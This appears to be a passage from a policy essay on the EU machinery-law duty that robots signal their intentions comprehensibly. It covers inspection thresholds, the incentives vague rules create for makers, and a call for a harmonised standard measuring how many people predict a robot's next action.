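Broad duties are useful because they outlast particular designs. The ban on unexpected starts works as well for a robot with a learned policy as for a press from the 1970s. A rule requiring every robot to light up the next tray would be useless for a humanoid that carries boxes and for a worker who can't see the light. Broad duties also leave makers free to find better signals.

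The objection is that neither makers nor inspectors can tell when a robot has communicated "in a comprehensible manner", because the law doesn't specify how often people must understand its signals. In the experiment with the robot dog, people were right 58 percent of the time with lights and 88 percent with written phrases. An inspector who required 50 percent would accept both signals, one who required 80 percent would accept only the phrases, and one who required 90 percent would reject both. Since 27 countries enforce the same wording, a maker could pass in one and fail in another.

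Vague requirements also favour makers who do the least to meet them. If a company runs a trial and finds that 82 percent of people understand its robot, it has a record showing that 18 percent do not. A competitor that just adds a blinking light and declares its robot comprehensible has no such record. Until somebody sets a threshold for how many people must understand a robot, an authority would find it easier to act against the company that ran the trial.

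This is a reason to add a test to the duty rather than drop it. Other broad duties in machinery law were just as unclear until standards specified what engineers should measure. The Commission can ask the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard. If they refuse or fail to deliver one, it can, under certain conditions, write common specifications itself. A useful standard would set the minimum share of people who must predict the robot's next action correctly and a separate, much lower limit on the share who are confidently wrong. It would also extend the test to bystanders, whom the duty does not cover.

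For now, the older, narrower rules protect the canteen worker better because an inspector can check whether the arm meets them. The inspector can press the stop button, measure where the arm comes to rest, and try to restart it without a reset. If the maker claims that the worker can also understand what the arm will do next, the inspector could at least ask how many people the maker tested this with.
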